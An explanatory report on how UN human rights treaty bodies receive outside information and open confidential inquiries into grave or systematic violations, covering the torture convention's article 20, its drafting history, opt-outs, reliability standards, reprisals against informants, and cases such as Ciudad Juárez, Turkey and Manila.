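# How treaty monitoring bodies receive outside reports and investigate grave violations, and proposals to monitor AI developers the same way

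## What treaty bodies are and which of them can open an inquiry

A treaty body, or committee, is a group of independent experts that monitors whether states keep to one of the UN's human rights treaties. Nine committees monitor the nine main treaties, which cover civil and political rights, economic and social rights, racial discrimination, women, torture, children, migrant workers, disability and enforced disappearance. A tenth body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, visits places of detention. A committee can ask questions that a government has promised to answer, and it can publish its conclusions. It is not a court and cannot fine a government or free a prisoner, and governments often treat its conclusions as advice.

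Six of the nine committees can also open an inquiry, a confidential investigation of a State party (a state that has joined the treaty). A committee can decide on its own to open one after receiving reliable information about grave or systematic violations. "Grave" refers to the severity of the harm and "systematic" to its pattern. The Committee against Torture was the first to have this power, and the drafters of the later treaties used it as a model.

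The Committee against Torture has ten members. In the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984, Centre for International Law text), article 17 lets each State party nominate one of its own nationals, and the parties then elect the members by secret ballot for four-year terms. Members serve "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent the government that nominated them. Six members make a quorum, and decisions need a majority of those present. Other committees are larger; the women's committee, for example, has 23 members. The economic and social rights committee is unusual because the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ made up of governments, created it in 1985 and still elects its members.

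Treaty body members work part-time, meeting in Geneva for a few weeks at a time, and recently they have had fewer weeks to meet. According to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session after Adopting Concluding Observations* (2026), the Committee against Torture met for two sessions of three weeks in the year to 1 May 2026. It lost five weeks because of the UN's cash shortage, and it closed the spring session without knowing whether the next two would take place. The committee has to fit inquiries into that time along with its other work.

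### The ordinary tools

Much of a treaty body's work is reading state reports. A party to the Convention against Torture must report within a year of joining, and then every four years, on how it has carried out the treaty. The committee's members question a government delegation in public and then issue "concluding observations", a list of concerns and recommendations. In spring 2026, for instance, they pressed Gabon about its prisons, after overcrowding in the Libreville prison had reached between 400 and 700 per cent. A government can delay its review by not reporting on time. UN Geneva reported that, as of May 2026, 25 states had never sent their overdue first report, 40 were late with a later one, and another 52 reports were waiting for the committee to review them.

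An individual complaint works more like a lawsuit. A named victim, or someone acting for the victim, alleges a breach, the state has six months to answer, and the committee decides in closed session. The committee must reject anonymous complaints. It may take up a case only after the victim has tried the remedies available at home, unless those are unreasonably slow or unlikely to help. It can hear complaints only against states that have made a separate declaration accepting the procedure, which 71 of the 176 parties had done by May 2026. Since 1989 the committee has registered 1,335 complaints, decided 541 on the merits and found a violation in 230.

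States can also complain about each other, if both have made a declaration accepting this procedure. The accused state has three months to explain itself, and after six months either side may bring the matter to the committee, which tries to broker a settlement. If that fails, the committee's report is limited to a brief statement of the facts, with the two governments' submissions attached. Governments have been reluctant to use this procedure, and no UN treaty body received an inter-state complaint until 2018, when Qatar and the State of Palestine brought cases to the racial discrimination committee.

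An inquiry needs neither a complaining state nor a victim willing to be named. Article 20 does not require anyone to try the national courts first. The committee looks for a pattern, and anyone may send it material. The Belarus inquiry, which the committee summarised in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee against Torture* (2024), began in September 2020 with a statement from two non-governmental organisations, the Human Rights Center "Viasna" and the Belarusian Helsinki Committee. Forty-seven citizens had signed it, and the organisations attached testimony from 112 people who said that officials had tortured them after that summer's presidential election. Belarus objected, among other things, that it could not verify the allegations because the communication was collective. That would be a serious objection to an individual complaint, but in an inquiry the committee has to establish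 whether torture is habitual across much of a country, and 112 accounts taken together are relevant to that question.

Even so, inquiries are rare. In its undated guide *Committee against Torture*, the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), a network of non-governmental organisations, counts ten since the committee was created. That figure probably leaves out Belarus.

### From the 1503 procedure to article 20

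For its first two decades, the UN Commission on Human Rights held that it had no power to act on complaints from private individuals. The Economic and Social Council changed this on 27 May 1970 by adopting resolution 1503. Under the "1503 procedure", a small working group searched the letters for "a consistent pattern of gross and reliably attested violations". The worst situations went to the Commission, which discussed them in private. Letters were treated as evidence about a country, and their authors could expect neither a remedy nor news of the outcome. The procedure covered every state, whatever treaties it had joined, but the Commission members who judged each situation were diplomats representing other governments. The Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission in 2006, runs a successor procedure.

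Article 20 resembles this arrangement in its secrecy and its focus on patterns, but uses independent experts instead of diplomats. It is less clear how directly the article derives from the earlier procedure. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group on a Draft Convention against Torture* (1984) shows that the United States delegate cited resolution 1503 in that year's drafting talks, but as a source for the wording of article 3, on sending people to countries where they risk torture. For the inquiry article, one delegation cited the precedent of the International Labour Organization, which had long used inquiries, with considerable success in that delegation's view.

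By then the Soviet Union had given up its demand that the whole monitoring system be optional and was ready to accept a committee and compulsory reports. But it would accept article 20 only if it were optional for states. Its delegation argued that systematic torture always goes together with mass violations that become widely known at once, so nobody needs a special body to recognise them. It also argued that where the facts are uncertain, an inquiry could become a pretext for interfering in a sovereign state's affairs.

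Belarus in 2020 weakens the argument from publicity. It is close to the case the Soviet delegates described, since international media reported the violence within days. The government still denied every allegation, and by its own account its investigators had received about 5,000 complaints against officials and opened no criminal case on any of them. The violence could be widely known without any official body having found that it was systematic torture.

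The worry about pretexts is harder to dismiss, and many governments outside the Soviet bloc shared it. In the Newsday article *UN Divided Over Anti-Torture Pact*, Kroeger (1984) reported that the Soviet Union, India and Algeria objected to letting the committee act on information from any source, including the Western media. One official asked whether a television programme would trigger an international mechanism. Israeli officials feared the committee would become another forum for political attacks on their country. Richard Schifter, speaking for the United States, answered that it was better to risk some unfair publicity than to have no international body paying attention to torture. Most delegations in Geneva had taken a similar view and pointed to safeguards in the draft, which kept the committee in dialogue with the state throughout and allowed visits only with the state's consent.

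Some delegations had wanted the treaty to specify which sources its monitoring committee could use, but the drafters never did so. Instead, on 5 December 1984, the Netherlands revised the text on behalf of the sponsors in the General Assembly committee that deals with human rights. That committee's report, the United Nations' *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (1984), records the changes. The information now had to be "reliable", and the indications of torture in it had to be "well-founded" instead of "reliable". The monitoring committee would also have to consult the state before publishing a summary of its results, which the earlier text had left to its discretion. The wording that now governs whether an inquiry can start was therefore a late concession to governments nervous about who would write to the monitoring committee, though it sets a standard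 for the information without restricting who can supply it.

The question of consent remained. The Ukrainian Soviet republic and nine allies proposed an opt-in, which would limit inquiries to states that had made declarations accepting both individual and inter-state complaints. On 3 December the Byelorussian republic, today's Belarus, offered an opt-out instead, under which inquiries would apply to a state unless it declared otherwise on signing or joining. The sponsors had refused for months to make the article optional, but they accepted this compromise. *UN Panel OKs Anti-Torture Pact* (Kroeger, 1984) describes India promoting it among the non-aligned states and delegates breaking into applause when the chairman's gavel came down. The General Assembly adopted the convention five days later, on 10 December.

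Byelorussia had also proposed that the new committee decide by consensus instead of by majority, which would have let any one of its ten members block an inquiry. It withdrew the proposal on the last day.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out has greatly affected how many states can face an inquiry. Nineteen states are outside article 20 today, which leaves 157 of the 176 parties, or 89 per cent, open to an inquiry. The complaints procedure in the same treaty, which a state has to opt into, covers 40 per cent. Under the Ukrainian proposal, no more than 71 states could now face an inquiry, and perhaps fewer, since some might have withheld their declarations to avoid one. Part of the gap must come from governments disliking individual complaints more than inquiries, but inertia seems to account for much of it. Honduras, for example, joined the convention in 1996 and accepted individual complaints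 only in July 2024, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Convention against torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*).

A state can opt out under article 28 only when it signs or joins the convention, so it cannot opt out later in response to allegations. It can cancel the opt-out at any time. A state that did not opt out can escape article 20 only by leaving the whole convention, which takes a year, and the committee can still continue with any matter already under consideration. However, a state can withdraw a declaration accepting complaints at any time.

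### The six committees compared

Fifteen years passed before another committee received the power to open an inquiry. The later instruments kept the outline of article 20: reliable information, an invitation to the state to cooperate, a confidential investigation by members of the committee, and a visit only with the state's consent. They changed the trigger for an inquiry and the terms of consent.

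| Committee | Where the power comes from | Adopted | What the reliable information must indicate | Form of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | Convention against Torture, art. 20 | 1984 | "well-founded indications that torture is being systematically practised" | Opt-out (art. 28) |
| Women | Optional Protocol to the women's convention, art. 8 | 1999 | "grave or systematic violations" of rights in the convention | Opt-out (art. 10) |
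| Disabilities | Optional Protocol to the disabilities convention, art. 6 | 2006 | "grave or systematic violations" of rights in the convention | Opt-out (art. 8) |
| Enforced disappearances | Disappearances convention, art. 33 | 2006 | that a state "is seriously violating" the convention | No opt-out; every party accepts it by joining |
| Economic and social rights | Optional Protocol to the covenant on those rights, art. 11 | 2008 | "grave or systematic violations" of rights in the covenant | Opt-in (art. 11) |
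| Children | Optional Protocol on a communications procedure, art. 13 | 2011 | "grave or systematic violations" of rights in the convention or its two earlier protocols | Opt-out (art. 13) |

Guides for campaigners tend to blur the distinction in the last column. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which trains human rights defenders, states in its *Inquiries* that a committee can begin an inquiry only if the state has recognised its competence to do so. Read literally, that describes only the economic and social rights committee. A state that ratifies that committee's 2008 protocol accepts individual complaints, but it must make a separate declaration to accept inquiries, and only a handful of states, including Portugal and Finland, have done so. For the committees on torture, women, disabilities and children, a state that ratifies the relevant treaty or protocol accepts inquiries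 unless it opts out.

The protocols require an extra step of consent that the torture convention does not. A protocol is a separate treaty, so a state that joins the women's convention but never ratifies the 1999 protocol is not subject to inquiries, even without opting out. Bangladesh, Belize and Colombia ratified the protocol but opted out of inquiries.

The disappearances convention is the strictest of the six on paper, because the power is in the main treaty and no clause lets states opt out of it. The convention uses the term "visit" where the other texts use "inquiry", and the state must still agree to the visit. Separately, under article 34, the committee may bring the matter to the General Assembly if it has "well-founded indications" of widespread or systematic disappearances.

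Three committees cannot open inquiries: the Human Rights Committee, which monitors civil and political rights, and the committees on racial discrimination and on migrant workers. The first two work under treaties from the 1960s, when no state had yet accepted an inquiry procedure. Since 1993 the racial discrimination committee has instead used a procedure it created itself, called "early warning and urgent action". This lets it take up a situation before the state's next report is due, often after a non-governmental organisation has written to it. The committee can ask the government for information and adopt a public decision or statement. The procedure is quicker than an inquiry and needs no special declaration from the state, but it works mostly by correspondence and does not normally produce detailed findings of fact.

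### Who has opted out of article 20

In spring 2026, the United Nations status list for the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* showed nineteen states outside the inquiry procedure: the Bahamas, China, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Fiji, Israel, Kuwait, Laos, Mauritania, Oman, Pakistan, Poland, Samoa, Saudi Arabia, St Lucia, Syria, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. Poland declared its opt-out when it signed the convention in 1986. In December 2025 it withdrew a separate reservation about taking disputes to the International Court of Justice but kept the opt-out. Cuba and Indonesia accept the inquiry procedure, set out in article 20, but declare that the committee must apply it in strict compliance with state sovereignty. Cuba adds that the committee must have the state's prior consent.

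Alphons Hamer, the Dutch delegate who had steered the convention through, defended the compromise in 1984, arguing that it would bring in countries that would otherwise have stayed away and bind them to the rest of the treaty. His argument can't be tested, but later events support it. At least thirteen states that once opted out have since withdrawn their declarations, beginning with Hungary in 1989 and including Chile, Russia, Ukraine, Morocco and, in 2018, Afghanistan. Of the ten governments behind the Ukrainian amendment, only Poland and Viet Nam remain outside the inquiry procedure. Belarus, whose delegate had proposed the opt-out, used it from 1987 until 3 October 2001, so the committee was able to investigate it two decades later.

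Five of the fourteen states that have joined the convention since the start of 2018 opted out, a far higher share than among the parties as a whole. They include the two most recent to join, Dominica in December 2024 and St Lucia in February 2026.

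## Who can send information and how a committee judges it reliable

An inquiry usually begins with a written submission to the UN human rights office in Geneva, which serves as the committees' secretariat. ISHR's *Engaging in inquiries*, a guide for human rights defenders, explains that an individual or organisation can send one without being registered with the UN or holding the accreditation that non-governmental organisations have for many UN meetings. A committee can also start an inquiry based on something it learned while reviewing a state's regular report, according to *The Investigative Mechanisms*, an older guide to the complaint and inquiry procedures. Organisations make most requests for inquiries because they are better placed than individuals to document a pattern.

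### What to send

There is no official form for submitting information, but the International Disability Alliance, a network of disabled people's organisations, has collected the guidance of the disability and women's committees. Senders should identify themselves, name the state, describe the facts and list the treaty rights at stake. Where possible, they should also explain how grave or systematic the violations are. Supporting documents go into numbered annexes, indexed by date, each with a short description. The text must be concise, free of abusive language and in one of the six UN languages, and must not rely only on mass media reports. The disability committee also asks for recommendations and for the names of others who could provide information, such as universities or local women's groups.

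None of this requires a lawyer, but it favours organisations that have staff and money. ISHR says an inquiry takes two to four years on average, and in its companion guide it warns that one could be "a lot of investment for minimal return". It recommends an English summary for any submission in another language, since most committee members may not be able to read the original. It also advises groups that contribute to an inquiry to form coalitions, because they carry more weight together. In all three successful cases ISHR describes, organisations requested the inquiry. Two organisations requested the one into violence against indigenous women in Canada, three requested the one on contraception in Manila, and a disability rights group requested the one on welfare cuts in the United Kingdom.

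It is hard to say how much the advantage matters, because committees keep rejected requests confidential and outsiders cannot compare the senders who succeeded with those who failed.

### Registration and secrecy

Under the Committee against Torture's 2023 rules of procedure, the secretariat must pass on any information that "is, or appears to be" meant for an article 20 inquiry, so a submission that doesn't cite the article should still reach the committee. The secretariat must refuse information about a state that has opted out of these inquiries. It enters the rest in a permanent register, which any member may consult, and circulates a short summary when necessary. Members who are nationals of the state concerned, or who work for it, may not attend the meetings on the case. The women's committee has similar rules, and according to a guide by the London School of Economics (LSE), the secretariat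 first checks whether a submission meets the technical requirements.

From this point on, the file is confidential, even from the person who sent it. ISHR says senders can expect "very little" afterwards. The torture committee's rules on inquiries require it to write to the government at several stages, but they don't require it to tell the sender anything. ISHR suggests asking committee members or international organisations whether an inquiry is under way, which mainly helps people who already have contacts in Geneva. Confidentiality may well make governments more willing to cooperate, and it can protect witnesses, but it also leaves a local group unable to tell whether the committee has rejected its submission or has not yet read it.

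Inquiry requests to the women's committee are now more likely to face a long wait. The committee had to cancel one of its three sessions in 2025 because of the UN's financial crisis. It expects such cancellations to cut the number of inquiry requests it can consider, according to a statement reported by Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the committee's working group on inquiries dealt with several pending cases and revised the procedural rules at the committee's session in early 2026.

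### What makes information reliable

The committees have never defined "reliable" in their rules. Rule 81 of the torture committee lets it check "the reliability of the information and/or of the sources" and obtain more material that substantiates the facts. The committee must then decide whether the information appears to meet the treaty's test of "well-founded indications". Rule 82 of the women's committee (CEDAW), in the text from before the 2026 revision, grants the same power to check, after which the committee must apply its own test of "grave or systematic violations". The committee can give the task to a working group.

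Both sets of rules let a committee choose whether to check the information it receives, but require it to decide whether that information is reliable. A committee can accept a thoroughly documented submission as it stands, or make its own enquiries about a thin one. The words "and/or" also allow it to judge the material separately from whoever sent it, which matters when a political opponent of the government holds authentic medical records or a respected organisation passes on a rumour.

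The women's committee must be "satisfied" that information is reliable before it contacts the government, while the torture committee needs only information that "appears" reliable. Even under the first, stricter-sounding test, it would make little sense to require near-certainty before hearing the government's side, since the immediate result under both tests is only a letter inviting the government to comment by a set date.

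Once the reply arrives or the deadline passes, the committee reviews everything again. Both committees may question the state's representatives, governmental and non-governmental organisations, and individuals, and may request documents from elsewhere in the UN. The rules do not mention court judgments, newspapers or national human rights institutions (public bodies that investigate abuses independently of the government), but the committees can accept all of these as "other relevant information", a phrase in both sets of rules. Under the women's committee's guidance, a television broadcast can support a request but cannot be its only basis.

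### How this differs from an individual complaint

The Committee against Torture handles both procedures under one treaty, so its rules allow a direct comparison.

| | Individual complaint | Request for an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send it | The victim, close relatives or an authorised representative; others only if the victim cannot act | Anyone |
| Anonymous material | The secretariat may not register it | The committee may consider it |
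| National courts | The victim must normally have tried them first | No such condition |
| Same matter before another international body | The committee must reject the complaint | No such condition |
| Urgent protection while the case is pending | The committee may ask the state for interim measures | The inquiry rules contain no such measures |
| Outcome | A decision on the victim's own case | Findings about the country, without an individual remedy |

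The secretariat can ask a complainant for a name, address, age and occupation, and it sends the text of the complaint to the government. Few people in a prison where guards torture inmates would risk filing one. LSE's guide recommends the inquiry procedure when practical obstacles or fear of reprisals keep people from filing complaints. Requesting an inquiry does not prevent those willing to take the risk from also filing a complaint about the same events.

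*The Investigative Mechanisms* points out, however, that anonymity may weaken the claim that the information is reliable, because the committee then has no source to assess. As a compromise, the women's committee's guidance lets senders give the committee their names and contact details but ask it not to disclose them. This protects them only in part, because the government has to learn enough about the allegations to answer them, and an account of what happened in one police station on one night may identify the witness.

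### The request about Ciudad Juárez

The women's committee's first inquiry, into killings in Ciudad Juárez, shows how these rules work. Ciudad Juárez is a Mexican city on the border with the United States. At the time it had about 1.5 million inhabitants and a fast-growing belt of assembly plants (maquiladoras) that employed mainly women. On 2 October 2002, Equality Now, based in New York, and Casa Amiga, a rape crisis centre in Ciudad Juárez, wrote to the committee. According to CEDAW (2004), their letter put the number of young women and girls killed in the Ciudad Juárez area since 1993 at more than 230, and alleged that most of the victims had worked in maquiladoras. The organisations supplied details and asked for an inquiry. Mexico had ratified the protocol less than seven months earlier and had not opted out.

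The committee already knew of the killings from its review of Mexico's regular report that August. It had received information for that review from a third organisation, the Mexican Committee for the Defence and Promotion of Human Rights, and had criticised the lack of results from the official investigations. According to CEDAW's *Report on Mexico* (2005), the committee asked two members, María Yolanda Ferrer Gómez and Maria Regina Tavares da Silva, to study the letter's allegations in detail in January 2003. They compared the allegations with the conclusions of other treaty bodies and the reports of two UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who each cover one theme. The rapporteur on extrajudicial executions had visited Mexico in 1999 and warned the authorities about impunity in the city. The rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers had taken up the murders during a visit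 in 2001.

Before that session ended, the committee concluded that the information was reliable and contained "substantiated indications" of grave or systematic violations. It asked the government to comment by 15 May.

Mexico replied on the day of the deadline with detailed information. It also invited the committee to visit, before the committee had asked to, and promised to carry out any recommendations. On 3 June the two organisations, now joined by the Mexican Committee, sent an update on newly discovered murders, threats against people demanding justice, signs that officials might be complicit, and a similar series of killings in Chihuahua City, the state capital. They attached a report by the women's rights rapporteur of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the regional monitoring body, who had visited Ciudad Juárez. The government sent two further notes about its investigations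 and a 40-point action plan. In July, about nine months after the first letter, the committee opened the inquiry and appointed the same two members to conduct it.

The committee's report does not explain in detail why it found the information reliable. Agreement among different sources seems to have counted most. Besides the UN and Inter-American experts, Mexico's own National Human Rights Commission had examined a group of the murder cases in 1998 and found negligence in how officials gathered evidence and identified the victims. In its reply, as the committee summarises it, the government mostly described what it was doing about the murders and did not dispute that they had happened.

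These sources were not entirely independent of each other. Local groups had sought outside attention for years, and the Inter-American rapporteur came after many of them had appealed to her, so some of the international reports may draw on the same witnesses as the letter. This is less likely for the 1998 findings, which came from a Mexican public body and concerned the authorities' own handling of the cases.

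The senders did not need to know the exact number of victims. When the two members visited Mexico in October 2003, they heard official totals of between 321 and 328 women murdered in Ciudad Juárez since 1993. An official count in February of that year had been 258. Non-governmental organisations gave a figure of 359, which may include Chihuahua City. Estimates of the number of disappeared women ranged from 44, according to the state authorities, to 4,500, according to the National Human Rights Commission. The official total of 321 came from a tally sponsored by the state's women's institute, which used newspaper reports because there were no reliable government records.

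The letter's "more than 230" looks like a cautious estimate compared with these figures. CEDAW wrote that the numbers were very important but "not the central issue". The sources agreed much more closely on murders involving sexual violence, with official counts of 90 and 93 and a non-governmental count of 98. The government itself reported that the courts had given judgment in only four of the 90.

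The committee found serious lapses in Mexico's compliance with six articles of the convention. It sent its findings to the government in January 2004 and published them a year later. In 2005, according to its annual report, CEDAW also invited all three organisations that had sent it information to submit their own assessment of the government's response, an opportunity most senders cannot expect.

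### Reprisals and the San José Guidelines

People who helped the inquiry were in danger while the committee members were still in the city. On 21 October 2003 two vans followed Marisela Ortiz, a prominent campaigner on the murders. A man blocked her car and told her they would kill her, but would first kill her children and her grandchildren, aged two and seven. That evening Norma Andrade, whose daughter was among the murdered women, came to the members' hotel to ask for help. The members raised the threats at the foreign ministry, and the federal authorities gave Ortiz protection. She had little trust in the state police, because an earlier offer of protection from them had led to more harassment. The committee's report does not establish who sent the vans.

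Mexico had a legal duty to protect her. Article 11 of the women's protocol requires states to ensure that nobody suffers ill-treatment or intimidation for communicating with the committee, and the committee may ask a state that breaches this duty to explain itself. In a torture inquiry, committee members must ask the state not to obstruct witnesses or retaliate against them or their families. No committee has its own guards or safe houses, so unless another body can help, it has to ask the government it is investigating to provide protection.

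In June 2015 the chairs of the treaty bodies met in San José, Costa Rica, and endorsed the United Nations' *Guidelines against Intimidation or Reprisals* (2015), known as the San José Guidelines. Under the guidelines, each committee should appoint at least one member as a rapporteur or "focal point" on reprisals. Anyone can tell this person about a threat in confidence, orally or in writing. The focal point assesses the allegation using other sources, such as UN field offices and civil society groups, considers with the people affected whether a response could make matters worse, and proposes a course of action to the committee's chair.

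The committee can begin its response with a discreet letter or a meeting with the state's diplomats. It can request specific protection measures and set the government a deadline for reporting on them. It can also publish the correspondence on its website, speak to the media, ask the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to help, or take the matter to the Human Rights Council. To prevent reprisals, it can accept information confidentially. The guidelines cover threats from private individuals as well as officials, which is important in a case like Ortiz's. But each committee may adapt the guidelines, and governments never signed them.

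Eight of the ten treaty bodies had adopted the San José guidelines on reprisals by June 2016, according to a UN report hosted by ISHR. The women's committee and the economic and social rights committee had not. In June 2024 a senior UN official was still encouraging the economic and social rights committee to adopt them (United Nations, 2025). Every treaty body now has someone responsible for handling reprisals (United Nations, 2024). The Committee against Torture has also adopted its own guidelines, which follow the San José text and expressly cover people who cooperate with an article 20 inquiry.

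It is much less certain that any of this makes informants safer. The evidence is individual cases, most of them from outside the inquiry procedure. In *Ramirez and others v. Mexico*, a committee handling a complaint used the guidelines' provision on protection measures. In an open letter published by the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ 2017), non-governmental organisations welcomed this as a major development but called the case typical of many states' "unwillingness or inability" to comply. After reprisals in Kyrgyzstan, a committee sent the government a public letter of questions. In ISHR's *Effective and coordinated response to reprisals is required*, Olga Abramenko of the organisation ADC Memorial recalled being "relieved and comforted" by the committee's support. Such support has some value to people under threat, but her account does not show whether the government changed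 its behaviour.

Better evidence would be hard to collect because usually nobody publishes a private letter that succeeds, and people too frightened to write to a committee do not appear in any list of cases. Reported reprisals could therefore rise because governments had become harsher or because victims had become more confident.

The most recent evidence concerns the UN as a whole and is discouraging. *Ending Intimidation and Reprisals Against Those Who Cooperate with the UN* (Sinclair, 2026), a submission for ISHR, devotes more than sixty pages to cases and separately lists some unresolved ones that the UN Secretary-General's annual report on reprisals has stopped following up. The UN's senior official on reprisals, Assistant Secretary-General for Human Rights Ilze Brands Kehris, works mainly through private talks with governments. Sinclair found no sign that Brands Kehris had ever raised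 a specific case in public, and argues that public statements can deter reprisals. Silence may sometimes be safer for a victim, and Sinclair accepts that private approaches are part of the job. But Sinclair also notes that Brands Kehris has no clear public policy on how she handles cases, so someone deciding whether to write to a committee cannot find out in advance what help to expect.

Other governments have not applied much pressure either. At the Human Rights Council's first debate on the Secretary-General's reprisals report, in September 2018, Germany was the only state to raise a specific case. Half of the states named in the report spoke to deny the allegations.

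## What makes a violation grave or systematic

Reliable information can lead to an inquiry only if it describes the kind of violation the treaty specifies. The torture committee looks for torture that is "systematically practised", the disappearances committee for a state "seriously violating" its convention, and the other four committees for "grave or systematic violations". None of the treaties defines these words, so the committees have had to interpret them, mostly in their inquiry reports.

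Under the torture convention, the committee can open an inquiry only if the torture forms a pattern. Even if guards torture a prisoner to death, it cannot open an inquiry into that death alone. The women's committee can investigate violations that are either grave or systematic. *The Investigative Mechanisms* interprets this as covering even "an isolated but egregious violation". CEDAW South Asia's *Inquiry Procedure*, a guide to the women's protocol, gives the example of officials forcibly evicting 200 single mothers and their children from one public housing building. Less severe abuses can also qualify if they form a pattern.

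Committees that publish findings usually describe the violations as both grave and systematic. The children's committee did so for Chile and, according to Human Rights Watch's *France Failing Unaccompanied Migrant Children* (2025), for France. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has been less precise. Its 2018 report on Spain concluded that its findings indicated "grave or systematic violations", which repeats the treaty's wording without choosing between the two. Its findings on the United Kingdom were similarly unclear until it confirmed that the violations were both, according to *UN confirms that UK government's treaty violations were both grave AND systematic* (Pring, 2017). The treaty's wording is legally sufficient, but it gives a government little indication of what the committee thinks is wrong.

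### Turkey and the definition of systematic torture

The Committee against Torture set out its definition in its first published inquiry, on Turkey. Turkey had joined the convention in 1988 without opting out of inquiries. In April 1990 the committee examined material from the human rights organisation Amnesty International and found it credible. The government replied that the committee was exceeding its powers and refused to cooperate. A new government took office in November 1991 and agreed to a visit.

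Two members of the UN Committee against Torture, Dipanda Mouelle and Voyame, visited Ankara and Diyarbakir, a city in the south-east, in June 1992. They spoke freely with prisoners and gathered dozens of testimonies, and a medical expert examined people who said that officials had tortured them. The authorities kept the members out of some Interior Ministry premises in Diyarbakir. In its summary of the inquiry, the committee (1994) explained that torture is systematic when the cases are "habitual, widespread and deliberate in at least a considerable part of the territory", rather than chance events of one place or time. *Reporting under the Convention against Torture* (2024), a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), still gives this definition. It lists Lebanon, Egypt and Belarus as the latest countries where the committee found systematic torture.

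The findings on Turkey show roughly what each of the four elements requires, though the committee did not go through them one at a time.

Torture is **habitual** when it is a regular way of treating detainees. The committee admitted it could prove only a small number of cases "with absolute certainty". It relied instead on the witnesses' close agreement about the techniques, places and circumstances, which would be unlikely if individual officers had just lost their tempers.

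"Widespread" and "a considerable part of the territory" overlap but differ. Torture could be widespread among one city's police stations and unknown everywhere else. The committee set no minimum number of victims or percentage of the country, and it did not require the practice to occur across all state institutions. It found systematic torture in various premises under the Interior Ministry, while places of detention under the Justice Ministry posed "no problems" under article 20.

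**Deliberate** is the most confusing element, because the committee added that torture can be systematic "without resulting from the direct intention of a Government". The two statements are consistent if the intention is that of the people who inflict the pain. The convention's definition of torture requires them to act intentionally and for a purpose, such as getting a confession. The government's part may be smaller. The committee mentioned local officials who depart from central policy, laws that leave room for torture, and factors that a government has difficulty controlling.

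Turkey was such a case. Its government had publicly condemned torture and reported 115 investigations into 547 suspected perpetrators in the first eight months of 1992. A new law shortened police custody and gave many suspects access to a lawyer. In the month before it took effect, 126 of 8,613 suspects in police custody had a lawyer's help, and in the month after, 999 of 7,593 did. The committee welcomed all this but saw an "obvious discrepancy" between the authorities' intentions and what happened on Interior Ministry premises, and warned that some departments risked becoming "a State within a State".

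A finding of systematic torture therefore does not mean that ministers ordered it. This makes the definition usable, since investigators rarely obtain written orders to torture. But a government that tries to stop torture and fails gets the same label as one that organises it, and readers have to look at the rest of the report to tell them apart.

Turkey rejected the allegations. It called the non-governmental organisations "deeply politicized" and said most of the witnesses were presumed terrorists whose strategy was to claim torture. Consistent testimony does not fully answer this objection, because people following a common strategy would also tell consistent stories. But some of the evidence did not depend on their word. The committee asked Turkey to demolish unlit solitary cells known as "coffins", which measured about 60 by 80 centimetres, so an inmate could only stand or crouch. The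 government formally committed to following the recommendations on solitary cells.

### Manila's contraception order

The women's committee had to define both "grave" and "systematic", and it did so in its inquiry on the Philippines, published in 2015. In 2000 the mayor of Manila had issued an executive order that promoted "natural" family planning and discouraged condoms, pills, intrauterine devices and sterilisation. The city's health centres and hospitals stopped providing these methods, although the order did not expressly ban them. Women with money could still buy contraceptives privately, so the order mainly affected the poor. In 2011 a later mayor issued a second order, which denied city funding for "artificial birth control".

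The committee called violations grave if they were likely to cause substantial harm to the victims, judging by the violations' scale, prevalence, nature and impact. The finding did not require proof that officials were cruel or that anyone had used force. In Manila, the harm included unplanned pregnancies, unsafe abortions, and the illness and death that can follow them.

The committee considers violations "systematic" when the acts behind them are organised and unlikely to have occurred at random. It added that a state can systematically deny women equal rights deliberately or through discriminatory laws and policies, "with or without" that purpose. The Manila order easily met this test because it was an official policy that the city had applied for more than 12 years.

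Both committees accept that a practice can be systematic without the national government intending it. The torture committee infers a practice from many separate acts, which officials usually deny, whereas the women's committee can begin with a published order and examine its effects on people. The women's committee also has no territorial requirement. Manila proper, which had about 1.7 million of the country's more than 90 million inhabitants, would hardly be a "considerable part" of the Philippines under the Turkish definition.

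### Children, disability and disappearances

In its inquiry on Chile's residential homes for children, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2022) used almost the same definitions as the women's committee. It added that the violations were graver because the state owes special protection to children who cannot live with their families. These children were in the homes because the state had undertaken to keep them safe.

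In its report on Spain, the disability committee reused the sentence about intent, replacing women with disabled people. It also gave weight to the number, diversity and continuing nature of the violations, and to the links between them. For example, an assessment could send a child to a special school, where pupils usually did not receive the ordinary school certificate. Without that certificate, they had little chance of a job outside a sheltered workshop. Each step might look minor by itself, but the committee treated them as parts of one system.

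The UN General Assembly's *International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance* (2006) sets a different test. A state must be "seriously violating the provisions" of the convention. The text does not specify whether seriousness depends on harm, numbers or persistence, and presumably any of them could count. The provisions include duties to search for the disappeared and to investigate, so a state could seriously violate the convention by failing to act after people disappear. ReliefWeb's *Committee on Enforced Disappearances to visit Colombia* (2024) paraphrases the test as "serious violations", which probably means much the same.

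Few cases show where this threshold lies. The annual report of the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances lists visit reports on Mexico in March 2022 and Iraq in March 2023, and Colombia followed in late 2024. All three countries have tens of thousands of missing people, so none was a borderline case. The phrase "widespread or systematic" sets the threshold for taking a situation to the General Assembly, a separate step that the committee has invoked over Mexico. It is not part of the test for a visit.

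### When failing to act is a violation

Many of the people who cause the harm in these cases do not work for the government. Most of the murderers in Ciudad Juárez were unidentified, and private organisations ran many of the Chilean homes. A committee can still hold the state responsible, either because the law treats the private body as part of the state or because the state had a duty to prevent or respond to the harm.

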